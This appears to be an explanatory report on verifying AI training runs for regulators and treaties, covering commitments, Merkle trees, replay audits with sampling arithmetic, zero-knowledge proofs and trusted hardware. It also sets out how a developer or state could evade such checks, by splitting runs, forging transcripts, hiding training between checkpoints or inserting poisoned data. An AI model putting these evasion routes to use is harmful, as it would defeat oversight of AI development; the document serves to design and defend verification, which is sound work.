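# Training replay, zero-knowledge proofs and trusted execution as ways to verify AI training

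## What must be proved about a training run, and to whom?

Verifying AI training means checking a developer's account of how it made a model without relying on the developer's word. Some rules already depend on such accounts. The European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if its training used more than about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a US executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ until its revocation in 2025. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) points out that both relied on developers to report their own totals. An international agreement on AI development would need the same kind of figures from governments, which have stronger motives to misstate them.

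In computer security terms, the Prover is the party that trained the model and must show that its account of the run is true. The Verifier, which may be a regulator, an inspectorate or a rival state, checks that account. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), on which later proposals build, assumes that the Prover will break a rule only if it can still appear compliant. A check that catches cheating with high probability is good enough against such a Prover, but no check helps much against one that does not mind being caught.

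### The parts of a training run

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Training adjusts the weights over a long series of nearly identical steps until the predictions are good.

Each step begins with a forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of text through the model and compute the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted the text. In the backward pass, they work back from the loss through the model's layers to compute a gradient for every weight, which is how much a small change in that weight would raise or lower the loss. The chips then update the weights. In the simplest method, they subtract from each weight its gradient times a small number called the learning rate.

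Real runs use a more elaborate update rule, called the optimiser. AdamW, the common choice, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to scale the update. These averages are the optimiser state. Two runs with identical weights but different optimiser states will diverge at the next update, so a checkpoint, the saved state from which training can resume, must include both the weights and the optimiser state. A segment is the part of the run between two successive checkpoints.

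The running example is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per weight per token (a multiplication and an addition), and a backward pass takes roughly four. Multiplying the combined six operations by 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion tokens gives 3.8×10²⁵ operations, which is the total Meta reports. The learning-rate schedule covered 1.2 million steps.

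No single chip could hold this model. At two bytes per weight, the weights take up about 810 GB, and the Nvidia H100 chips that Meta used have 80 GB of memory each. If each of AdamW's averages takes four bytes, the optimiser state adds another 3.2 TB. *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) explains how Meta divided the work among 16,384 H100s. For most of the run, Meta split the computation in each layer across 8 chips and the stack of layers across 16 groups of chips, so each copy of the model used 128 chips, and there were 128 copies. In each step, every copy processed its own 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens, which came to about 16 million tokens across all the copies. The chips then combined their gradients so that every copy made the same update.

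An inspector who opened one chip's memory would find only a small part of the model, which can't be interpreted without the rest. Repeating a training step exactly is also harder than it sounds, because the last digits of a computed sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added.

Large runs are also interrupted and changed partway through. Over one 54-day period Meta counted 466 interruptions, most of them unexpected. Hardware caused most of the unexpected ones, and a single failed chip could force the whole job to restart. Meta attributed six of the interruptions to silent data corruption, in which a chip returns wrong values without raising an error. If such a fault had gone unnoticed, an honest record would contain a step that nobody could reproduce. During the run, the engineers also doubled the batch size twice, raised the share of non-English text, added more mathematics and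 dropped data that turned out to be poor. The final pre-trained model was an average of several late checkpoints, so its weights are not the output of any one step.

Llama 3.1 405B is used here because its figures are public, but it is a 2024 model and frontier runs have since grown. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020. It lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ operations, as the largest known run. A New York Times count, relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI: AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷, about 26 times the Llama figure. Llama's design also makes it an easy case. It is a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, whereas many newer models use only a fraction of their weights at a time and go through much more reinforcement learning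 (training on the model's own scored attempts at a task) after their initial training.

### The claims

More law applies to the amount of compute used than to any other claim about a training run. A rule may cap total operations or, as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes, set a threshold for processing speed in operations per second. For a run like Llama's, a Verifier sure of the number of weights and the number of tokens can calculate the total. It is harder to establish where a run begins. Shavit describes a Prover that reports one long run as a series of short ones, each "initialised" at the weights where the previous one stopped, so that every piece stays under the threshold. He proposes requiring starting weights to be generated from a short seed by a known pseudorandom generator, so that the Verifier can regenerate them.

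Claims about procedure concern the code and settings, such as the model's architecture, the learning rate, the fraction of steps that used reinforcement learning, and whether the developer carried out required safety training. Claims about data concern what the model was trained on, for instance whether the text included code for exploiting software flaws. A developer can fairly easily show that a particular document was in the data, but showing that no document of a certain kind was there means searching all of it, and a small forbidden addition takes little computing to train on. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts a rule on 90 per cent of a frontier model's training data as within its scope, but not necessarily a rule on all of it.

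The Prover must also show that these weights came from this run. The other claims mean little without this one, since a Prover could show faultless records for a modest model and deploy a different one. Shavit argues that the link can be checked because the weights are the nearly deterministic result of the settings, the random seed and the data in order. Even one chip's share of the weights, rounded to a single bit each, could take far more than 2^1,000,000 values, so it should be very hard to invent a different history that ends at the same numbers. He calls this plausible and leaves a proof to future work. For Llama, the link would also have to cover the averaging of checkpoints and then six rounds of post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

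Rules can combine these claims. In one of Shavit's examples, a model trained to write code by reinforcement learning, using more than a set number of operations, must not exceed a set score on a specified test. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds negative claims, such as that the chips did not perform certain operations. Proving a negative claim requires an account of everything the chips did.

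Baker and colleagues distinguish between whether the Prover's declaration is accurate and whether the run it describes complies with the rule. A developer might honestly declare a forbidden run and hope that nobody notices. Replay, zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware mainly establish whether the declaration is accurate. Once the Verifier can rely on the training transcript (the record of code, settings, random seeds, ordered data and saved checkpoints), it can check compliance by running tests on that transcript.

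### Commitments and Merkle trees

A transcript is of little use if the Prover can rewrite it after learning what the Verifier means to check. The remedy is a commitment. A cryptographic hash function H turns any file, however large, into a short string, typically 32 bytes, in such a way that nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same string. A Prover that publishes the hash of a file today can show the file next year, and anyone can confirm that it has not changed. Meanwhile the hash gives the contents away only to someone who can guess them. (If the secret is one of ten likely learning rates, an outsider can hash all ten, so careful schemes mix in a random number.)

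A single hash of a whole data set has a drawback: checking it means opening everything. A Merkle tree gets round this. Suppose the data consist of four batches, A, B, C and D. The Prover hashes each batch, then hashes the results in pairs:

- P = H(H(A), H(B))
- Q = H(H(C), H(D))
- R = H(P, Q)

The Prover publishes only R, the root. Later the Verifier asks to see batch C, and the Prover sends C together with H(D) and P. The Verifier hashes C, combines the result with H(D) to get Q, then combines Q with P and checks that the result is R. If the Prover had changed even one comma in C, the result would not match. The Verifier never sees batches A, B or D. Doubling the number of batches adds only one hash to what the Prover must send. For 1.2 million batches, one per step of a Llama-sized run, the Prover would send the batch and 21 hashes, which total less than 700 bytes.

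The same method works for weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the trainer publish, before the first training step, one hash covering a description of the architecture and procedure and the Merkle roots of the data set and the initial weights. Meta changed its data mid-run, which suggests that a real trainer would need to file amendments.

A Prover can commit to a false account of its training run. The commitment stops the Prover from changing that account later, but a separate check is needed to test whether it is true.

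### Three ways to test the story

Replay means redoing part of the training. *OVIG* (2026) describes a recent version for customers who pay another firm to train a model. The firm trains to a published specification, saves checkpoints (including optimiser state) at regular intervals and commits to them. After the firm has committed, a random draw selects segments to audit. Sampling arithmetic determines how many are needed. For each selected segment, a committee re-executes the training from the starting checkpoint and checks that its result matches the committed end checkpoint within an experimentally set tolerance. The firm is paid only if every sampled segment passes. Where the data and weights are secret, Shavit proposes running the replay on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

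A zero-knowledge proof lets the Verifier check a claim about training without repeating the computation or seeing any secrets. The Prover produces a mathematical object that establishes a statement such as "there are weights and a batch of data matching these published hashes, and the declared update applied to them gives new weights matching this other hash". The Verifier runs a short check on the object and learns that the statement holds, but nothing else about the weights or the data. The proof is sound, meaning that a false statement passes with at most a stated, tiny probability. A proof might cover every step of a run. Alternatively, under the plan of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the Prover commits to its intermediate results throughout the run and proves only the steps that the Verifier picks at random.

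A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that shields code and data even from the machine's owner. When a program loads, the hardware takes a hash of it and signs that hash with a private key inside the chip, producing a statement called an attestation. A Verifier can trace the signature back to the manufacturer's key and compare the hash with that of an approved training program. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research meeting by the organisation FAR.AI, such features already exist in modern processors and some AI chips, and they require trust in the hardware's designer and maker. An attestation only identifies the software that was loaded, so that software must log anything else the Verifier wants to know, such as data hashes or step counts. The TEE must also be in place before training begins.

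### A company under the law, a state under a treaty

How strong the evidence must be depends on who is asking. A regulator checking a company under its own country's law can impose civil and criminal penalties and require the company to keep records that prove compliance, much as financial regulators do. The company will want to protect its trade secrets, but it can take a dispute to court, and it probably cannot tamper with chips at the factory.

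Most of this does not hold between rival states. The Prover is a government, or a company with a government behind it, and may use professional hackers and sophisticated attacks on the hardware. Shavit adds that a government could make several firms contribute chips to one run, so that each firm's share looks small. The Verifier is a foreign power that might want to copy the weights it inspects, and Baker and colleagues observe that past verification methods had to avoid leaking security secrets to be politically acceptable. States have nonetheless accepted intrusive checks before. Under the START treaties, Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random in return for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

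A method that satisfies a regulator may be worthless between states, so each route needs judging in both settings.

### Runs that nobody declares

All three methods can test whether a declared training run took place as described, but none can show that the Prover did not also carry out an undeclared run. Shavit suggests that responsible companies publish hashed transcripts, but concedes that this would not prove they had trained no undisclosed models.

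Meta's cluster for the Llama run had about 24,000 GPUs, and the pre-training used at most 16,384 of them. Even a flawless proof of the declared run would not cover the other 8,000 or so. Those GPUs could have performed about 1.9×10²⁵ operations at the same rate per GPU over the same time, nearly twice the European threshold.

Baker and colleagues divide undeclared computing into hidden uses of known data centres and hidden data centres. They warn that a verification regime is roughly as strong as its weakest part, since a Prover who wants to cheat will choose the violation least likely to be detected. Outside sensing is meant to catch hidden uses of known data centres. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the current feeding a GPU and flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows containing prohibited training, even when he disguised the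 training in five different ways. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses the same problem with a network tap that hashes and timestamps all traffic into and out of a data centre, so that the Prover must later match it to declared work. That paper explicitly excludes hidden data centres. To find those, Baker and colleagues look to inspections that confirm where chips are, whistleblowers and national intelligence agencies.

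## How does an inspector check a run by replaying parts of it?

Retraining a whole model to check it would take as much computation as the original run. The result would also be hard to interpret, because small rounding differences build up until two honest runs end with different weights. Replay relies on short stretches of training being more repeatable. A hundred steps run twice from the same saved state, with the same batches in the same order, should produce nearly the same weights both times.

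### One audit, step by step

Suppose that a treaty requires a checkpoint every 100 steps. A run of Llama's length, 1.2 million steps, then has 12,000 segments.

Before training starts, the Prover commits to its code, settings, random seeds and data, including the order in which the run will use the data. During the run, it also commits to a record of each segment. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), a design that lets scientists check one another's training runs, requires each record to include the checkpoint at the start of the segment, the identity of the batches used, and the weights at the end. The Prover gathers these records into a Merkle tree and publishes the root.

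The segments for audit are drawn at random only after the Prover has made its commitment. If the Prover knew the draw in advance, it could train honestly on those segments and do as it liked in the others. The random numbers must therefore come from something that did not exist at the time of the commitment. Nguyen and colleagues suggest the hash of the next block on a public ledger. Alternatively, two governments could each commit to a secret number, then reveal both and combine them, so that neither government controls the result.

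Checkpoints are large, so the Prover would like to delete them early. Nguyen and colleagues allow this by drawing segments to check after each epoch (one pass through the data), which cuts storage by a factor of 5 to 17 for their small models. But if the total number of draws is fixed, the Prover can count them and will know after the last one that nobody will check the rest of the run. They propose checking each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that past draws give the Prover no information about later ones, but they have not yet built this.

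For each drawn segment, the Prover hands over the opening checkpoint, the batches and the closing weights, and the Verifier checks them against the published root. The Verifier loads the checkpoint, runs the declared code on the declared batches for 100 steps, and compares its result with the Prover's. Let w be the opening weights, w′ the Prover's closing weights and ŵ the Verifier's. The error is

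e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

where the bars denote the length of a vector. In words, e is the gap between the two results as a share of the distance that the weights travelled. A perfect match gives 0. A Prover that skipped the training and filed the opening weights again as the closing ones would score exactly 1. Honest replays usually give a small number above 0 because of rounding, so the Verifier needs a tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues set theirs by replaying segments of a run of their own and allowing ten times the largest error they saw.

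The segments must also belong to a single run that ends at the model in question. The Verifier can check this for all 12,000 segments using only the hashes, without replaying any. Each segment's final weights must match the next segment's starting weights, the first checkpoint must follow from the declared seed, and the last must match the delivered model. If a developer averages several late checkpoints, as Meta did, the Verifier can redo the average.

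### From stolen models to treaties

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed the method as a way for the owner of a stolen model to show that it was theirs. A thief has the final weights but not the training history, so the owner can settle the dispute by producing that history: weights saved every k steps, the batches used in between, hashes of the data, and the settings. A court or other arbiter then checks the record by re-running part of the training. A company that spreads its training over strangers' machines can use the same kind of record to confirm that those machines did the work.

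Jia and colleagues' procedure re-ran the largest weight changes in each epoch rather than a random sample. They reasoned that honest updates tend to be small and that a forger's shortcuts leave big jumps. Their security goal was to make forging a record take at least as much work as training the model, which is enough to defeat a thief who steals to avoid that work.

Replay alone is not enough to catch a government that cheats. Shavit noted in 2023 that under a treaty the Prover did the real training itself, so it holds the true transcript and could use it to forge a false one. It might also be willing to pay double the cost of the run to hide what it did. He proposed tying the transcript to evidence that the Prover did not write. At random moments, firmware (low-level software built into a device) briefly halts a chip, copies the part of the model in its memory to storage, and keeps a hash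 of the copy. Later an inspector reads the hash off the chip. The Prover must then produce the matching weights and a transcript that leads to them, and the inspector uses replay to check whether the transcript really produces those weights.

Inspectors would need to check only a sample of chips. Shavit calculated that, for an owner of 100,000 H100s, checking about 60 chips a year gives a 90 per cent chance of catching, within a month, a run that goes well past 1.27×10²⁶ operations. This assumes that each chip logs a snapshot about once every ten days. Smaller runs leave traces on fewer chips, so catching them takes many more inspections, about 13,300 a year for a limit of 5.76×10²³ operations, the size of DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla. This was a design, and Shavit left its central component, a replay test that is both efficient and provably hard to fool, as an open problem.

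After researchers showed that a Prover could forge transcripts that passed the early tests, later protocols added checks on the starting weights, the order of the data, and every checkpoint instead of only the sampled ones. Several of these checks come from Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (NeurIPS 2023). Their goal was to prove exactly which data produced a model, which is harder than proving ownership.

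One check concerns the random seed, which is computed from hashes of the whole data set. Any change to the data changes the seed, which in turn changes the starting weights and the shuffled order of the batches, so the Prover can't tailor its data to an order it already knows.

Another check uses the fact that a model's memorisation of a text is strongest just after training on it. Choi and colleagues measured memorisation by taking the model's average loss on texts outside the training data and subtracting its loss on a given training text. A larger difference means stronger memorisation. In their runs of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, this measure peaked at the first checkpoint after the model was trained on the text and then faded. A Verifier can therefore test whether the texts claimed for each segment show this peak at the segment's end. The test needs only forward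 passes on about 1 per cent of the data, so the Verifier can run it on every segment. Together with the seed check, it used 1.3 per cent of the original training compute. The pattern was clearer in larger models, up to the largest they tried, which had one billion weights, but it was weaker near the end of training.

The memory test can't reveal texts that the Verifier doesn't know about. Hidden data can only show up as an unusually large change in the weights. Choi and colleagues could see such a change when they secretly added 50 per cent more text of the same kind to one segment, or 5 per cent more in the form of computer code. They concede that a modest addition to a few segments would go unnoticed.

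The protocol also does not cover reinforcement learning, because nobody can fix the model's own attempts in advance. A Verifier could still replay updates from logged samples, but would lose the seed check's protection. This gap matters more now than in 2023 because AI training has shifted towards reinforcement learning.

In separate research on model ownership, *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does not need the training data. The verifier constructs artificial data that would move the model along its recorded training path, then tests whether they resemble real data. However, the method picks the most convincing of several rival claimants, and a treaty inspector usually has only one. Chang and colleagues also said that the schemes based on retraining had still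 not been repaired, whereas Choi and colleagues had reported that their own checks stopped every forgery published by 2023.

*OVIG* is the most developed version of replay for firms that train models for paying customers. Its committee compares gradients instead of weights, and in tests it detected all five kinds of cheating tried. On Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, the audits added 14.3 per cent to the computation. Keeping evidence every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage by a factor of 1,996. The design assumes that most committee members are honest. It also relies on a cheating firm forfeiting a deposit, a penalty that may deter a contractor but would hardly deter a government.

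### How many segments are enough?

Call a segment false if replay would fail to reproduce it, and let f be the fraction of segments that are false. One random draw lands on an honest segment with probability 1 − f. If the Verifier makes n independent draws, all of them land on honest segments with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, and the Prover escapes. The probability of catching at least one false segment is therefore

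1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the Prover has falsified 1 per cent of the segments and the Verifier replays n segments chosen at random, the chance that it misses every falsified one is 0.99ⁿ. For a 99 per cent chance of detection, 0.99ⁿ must be no more than 0.01. This means n must be at least ln 0.01 / ln 0.99, which is about 458.2, so the Verifier must replay 459 segments.

The length of the run does not appear in this calculation. Of 12,000 segments, 459 make up 3.8 per cent. If the run were ten times as long, with segments of the same length, they would make up 0.38 per cent, and the Verifier would be just as likely to catch a Prover that had falsified 1 per cent of it. Opinion polls work in the same way, which is why a sample of a thousand people serves for a large country as well as for a small one. (The formula allows the same segment to come up twice. Drawing without repeats does slightly better,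 at 99.1 per cent instead of 99.0 for the run of 12,000.)

| Fraction of segments that are false | Segments to replay for 95% detection | Segments to replay for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on forgeries, using small networks of at most about 500,000 weights. Their simulated cheat stopped training early and faked the rest of the record. With ten segments replayed and a tenth of the training missing, the formula predicts that at most 35 per cent of runs should pass, and 31 to 49 per cent did. With three tenths missing, the predicted limit was 3 per cent, and 2 to 4 per cent passed. With half missing, the limit was 0.1 per cent, and none passed.

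The 49 per cent came from an image classifier, for which 22 of 45 forged runs passed. In 21 of them, none of the ten draws landed on a faked segment. In the other, a draw landed on the segment during which training had stopped, but the segment passed because 35 of its 50 steps were genuine and rounding had forced a loose tolerance for that network. The formula is valid only if a false segment always fails when replayed, and a loose tolerance can let one pass.

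Large samples also create a problem for honest Provers. If every sampled segment must match, a single false alarm fails an honest run. If 0.5 per cent of honest segments raise false alarms, independently of one another, an honest Prover would fail an audit of 459 segments about nine times in ten. To keep wrongful failures to 1 per cent of audits, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 46,000 segments. In practice a Verifier would have to treat a mismatch as a reason to investigate further, as Shavit proposes, because the cause might be a silent hardware fault of the kind Meta found.

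### What can fall between the samples?

The formula bases the number of draws on the fraction of segments that are false, so it offers little protection against a single false segment. If the Verifier replays 459 of 12,000 segments, the chance of including the false one is 3.8 per cent. To raise that chance to 99 per cent, the Verifier would have to replay 99 per cent of the run. Nguyen and colleagues put the chance of catching one altered segment at between 1.5 and 12 per cent in their much shorter runs.

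How much this matters depends on the rule. For a cap on total compute, or a rule about what most of the data must be, 100 ordinary steps out of 1.2 million are too few to matter. But a Prover could hide weeks of undeclared training between two checkpoints, and random draws would probably miss it. That much extra training should normally move the weights much further than an ordinary segment does, so a Verifier that measures the movement in all 12,000 segments, which takes little compute, would know where to replay. A sensible audit would therefore replay both randomly drawn segments and ones that look suspicious.

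Rules about dangerous content are harder to enforce by sampling. In Llama's run, 100 steps at the full batch size took in about 1.6 billion tokens, so a small forbidden addition could easily fit among them. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) bases its standard for harmful tampering on a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of doctored samples. If so, such tampering makes up a smaller share of larger runs, and the number of segments the Verifier must replay grows in proportion to the size of the run.

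### A light check on every step

Liu and Sharma respond by recording every update and replaying 1 per cent of them. A small program runs beside the training job, on the trainer's own machines, and logs one entry per step. Each entry holds a hash of the batch and fingerprints of the weights and optimiser state before and after the update. It also holds a hash of the previous entry, so nobody can later remove or insert a step unnoticed. Once the fingerprints are fixed, the program derives a random number from them to decide whether to re-execute the update and compare the results.

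Copying out and hashing all the weights at every step would be slow, so the program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed matrix Q that has relatively few columns, and hashes the much smaller product. Some changes to the weights leave this product unchanged, but Liu and Sharma prove that if Q has l columns, any such change must alter at least l + 1 weights in every row it touches. A trainer therefore can't evade the hash check by editing only a few weights. Each time the program re-executes an update, it also compares one randomly chosen weight, and this check is more likely to catch a change that is spread over many weights.

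The tests used language models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights. The largest, with 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs, took at most 1.19 times as long to train as usual and used at most 1.11 times the memory. The Verifier needs little computing power, since it can read the log as a stream on a single processor core.

On a model with 100 million weights, the Verifier rejected the log almost every time Liu and Sharma corrupted the weights at random. It was also nearly certain to reject a run in which they had inserted, removed or swapped training text in the amounts that earlier research associates with successful poisoning. They then used full knowledge of the fingerprint to search for altered weights that would leave it unchanged. The fingerprint still exposed every altered model they reported.

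These are good results, but the data tampering in the tests was spread evenly over the run, so it touched many steps. If the program re-executes 1 per cent of steps, and every false step would fail when re-executed, the probability that k false steps all go undetected is about 0.99ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore 50 per cent with 69 false steps and 99 per cent with 459, however long the run is. This improves on a fixed number of samples, because 459 steps are only 0.04 per cent of a run like Llama's, but the amount of replay grows with the length of the run. A single false step still has a 99 per cent chance of going undetected, and one step of Llama's training held up to 16 million tokens.

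The mathematical guarantee is also weaker than the experimental results. If a trainer finds a change that leaves the fingerprint intact, the proved chance of detecting each false step is only 1 per cent multiplied by the share of weights altered, and that share may be very small. The largest model tested was 200 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B.

Moreover, the logging program runs on the Prover's own machines. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the Prover can neither extract nor imitate it. That assumption may be good enough for their intended use, a public leaderboard on which researchers certify their training runs, but it is less safe against a state with professional hackers.

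### What the Verifier has to see

Whoever re-executes a segment needs the code, the segment's data and the checkpoint it starts from. Replaying only a sample of the segments limits how much of the data this exposes. If the run goes through its data once, replaying 3.8 per cent of the segments reveals 3.8 per cent of the data, but the share rises if the run makes several passes. Sampling protects the weights much less, because a single checkpoint from late in the run is nearly the finished model.

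The protocols differ in how much they reveal to the Verifier. Choi and colleagues assume that the Verifier may see everything and will keep it secret. *OVIG* does not keep the data private once a dispute begins. Jia and colleagues let the owner of a private data set publish only hashes at first and hand over the relevant items when somebody challenges the record. Shavit's trusted cluster reports only whether the run passed. In Liu and Sharma's system, the re-execution happens on the trainer's side, so the Verifier receives the starting state, the final model and the log, but need not see the training method or all of the data.

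The Verifier also has to examine the code and data as well as run them. A successful replay shows that the declared code and data lead to the recorded weights, but not that the code does only what the Prover says or that the data are what they appear to be. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed tests to detect code and data designed to fool partial re-execution among the open research problems. If the material is secret, such tests also have to run inside the trusted cluster, so the Prover must let software chosen by a rival read its most valuable files.

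## Can a zero-knowledge proof cover a whole training run?

Replay doesn't check the training between sampled segments, and it requires someone to read the Prover's data and checkpoints. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof avoids both problems, because the Prover can prove every step and the Verifier can check the proof without seeing the data or checkpoints. The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to generate the proof. Researchers have proved full training steps for small networks and fine-tuning steps for larger ones, but none of the systems below has proved a complete pre-training run for a model anywhere near the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

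### From a computation to a proof

These proofs belong to verifiable computing, which Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, define as cryptographic techniques for proving that a given computation was carried out correctly. Checking the proof typically costs much less than repeating the computation. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, list four properties that such a system needs:

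- Completeness means that an honest Prover with a true statement can always produce a proof that the Verifier accepts.
- Soundness means that a dishonest Prover with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. Liang and colleagues calculate a chance of about 1 in 2¹²⁷ for their own design.
- Zero knowledge means that the Verifier learns that the statement is true and nothing else about the hidden data.
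- Succinctness means that the size of the proof and the time needed to check it grow more slowly than the computation.

A system can have some of these properties without the others. Allen and colleagues warn that people in the cryptocurrency business often use "ZK" for proofs that are succinct but not zero-knowledge. Such proofs would be no use to a Prover that needs to keep its weights secret.

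To make a proof, the Prover rewrites the computation in a finite field, which is the set of whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, for some prime p, where counting wraps round to 0 at p. If p is 101, for example, then 60 + 50 = 9. Real systems use far larger primes. Field arithmetic has no rounding, so everyone who repeats a calculation gets the same answer. To turn a weight such as 0.75 into a whole number, the Prover multiplies it by a fixed scale and rounds the result. The proof therefore covers training done in whole-number arithmetic rather than the floating-point arithmetic that chips normally use.

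The Prover then breaks the computation into small operations and writes each one as an equation, called a constraint. If a program multiplies x by y and adds z, the constraints are u = x·y and v = u + z. A list of values for x, y, z, u and v that satisfies both equations is a correct record of the calculation. For a neural network, the list includes the weights and the output of every layer.

The Prover commits to the whole list. An ordinary hash would fix the values but would not let anyone calculate with them, so many systems use a polynomial commitment. The Prover treats the list as describing a polynomial. It can later reveal the polynomial's value at any point the Verifier names, with evidence that the value is right, without revealing the list.

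One random test can then replace a vast number of separate checks. Two different polynomials of degree d in one variable agree at no more than d points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. If the Verifier picks a point at random from a very large field, a false polynomial has almost no chance of matching the true one there. The Prover can avoid a live exchange by deriving each "random" point from a hash of everything it has sent so far, a technique called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic.

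### Checking a matrix product

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, and it is unusually easy to check. Take these three matrices, with a semicolon between rows:

- A = [1 2; 3 4]
- B = [5 6; 7 8]
- C = A·B = [19 22; 43 50]

Suppose first that the Verifier can see A, B and C. It picks a random pair of numbers, say r = (10, 3), and multiplies B by r to get (68, 94). Multiplying A by this result gives (256, 580). Multiplying C by r also gives (256, 580), so the claim passes. If the Prover had written 51 instead of 50 in C, multiplying C by r would have given (256, 583), and the claim would have failed. When the Verifier draws r at random from the field, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p.

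The saving grows with the size of the matrices. Multiplying two n × n matrices the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, while this check takes 3n². For n = 10,000, that is 1 trillion multiplications compared with 300 million.

The Prover wants to keep the matrices secret, so proof systems use a related method called the sumcheck protocol. The Prover turns each matrix into a polynomial in x and y that returns the matrix's entries when x (the row) and y (the column) are 0 or 1:

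- A(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y
- B(x, y) = 5 + 2x + y
- C(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy

For example, A(1, 0) = 3, which is the lower-left entry of A. The rule for multiplying matrices becomes

C(x, y) = A(x, 0)·B(0, y) + A(x, 1)·B(1, y)

and if C is correct, this holds for every x and y in the field, not just for 0 and 1.

The Verifier picks x = 10 and y = 3, and the Prover opens its commitment to show that C(10, 3) = 388. The Prover also sends a polynomial in one variable, g(t) = A(10, t)·B(t, 3), which equals 168 + 50t + 2t². The Verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 168 + 220 = 388. It then picks another random number, t = 5, and asks the Prover to open A(10, 5) and B(5, 3), which are 26 and 18. Their product, 468, equals g(5), so the Verifier accepts.

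A Prover that had committed to 51 instead of 50 would have to open C(10, 3) as 418, and would then need a false g whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 418. A false quadratic agrees with the true one at two points at most, so the last check would almost certainly fail. Each doubling of the matrix's width adds one round, so matrices with 16,384 rows and columns need only 14 rounds. The opened values are mixtures of secret entries and could leak a little about them, so a zero-knowledge version masks them with random numbers.

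### Why non-linear functions cost more

A network applies simple functions to individual numbers between its matrix multiplications. One of the simplest, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A chip does this in a single operation, but a finite field has no natural order, so its addition and multiplication provide no direct test for whether a number is negative.

The Prover can split the number into bits. Each bit b must satisfy the constraint b·(b − 1) = 0, which forces it to be 0 or 1, and one more constraint ensures that the bits make up the number. A 16-bit value needs 16 new secret values and 17 constraints. Newer systems use lookups instead. The Prover and the Verifier agree on a public table of inputs and outputs, and the Prover proves that every pair it used appears in the table. This takes less work, but the Prover still has to do some for every number that goes through the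 function.

Softmax, which turns a row of scores into positive shares that add up to 1, is the slowest part to prove. Language models use it in attention, the part of each layer that compares every token with the others. With 32 attention heads and 512 tokens, one layer has about 8.4 million scores, and doubling the length of the text quadruples that number. Liang and colleagues found that softmax took 56 to 64 per cent of the proving time on models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. The main weight multiplications took only 4.1 to 6.0 seconds out of a total of 41 to 59 seconds.

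### Folding many steps into one proof

A training run is a long chain of steps, so the Prover needs a proof for each step and a way to link the proofs. The Prover can link them with hashes, as between segments in replay, to show that each step starts from the weights and optimiser state with which the previous one ended.

For a run like Llama's, the Verifier would have 1.2 million such proofs to check. Recursion can combine them into one. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the Prover can prove that it did the checking. It proves steps 1 and 2 separately, then makes a third proof that valid proofs exist for both steps and that their hashes match. It keeps combining proofs in pairs, as in a Merkle tree, until one proof covers the whole run. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) uses recursion this way for a model's answers rather than its training, and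 its proofs stay the same size however much computation they cover.

Folding in the strict sense merges the claims before the Prover proves them. Suppose two steps must satisfy the same linear constraint, with a·x = b for one and a·x′ = b′ for the other. The Verifier picks a random r, and the Prover needs to prove only that a·(x + r·x′) = b + r·b′. If either claim is false, the merged claim is also false for all but at most one value of r. Constraints that multiply two secret values leave an extra term that the Prover must commit to separately.

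Both techniques help the Verifier much more than the Prover, which still has to process every step. Separate machines can work on different steps in parallel once the Prover has saved the states between steps, but this does not reduce the total work.

### From logistic regression to language models

Garg and colleagues produced the first practical proofs of training in 2023. They proved that a model resulted from running a declared algorithm on a committed data set, but the model was a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, with about 1,000 weights.

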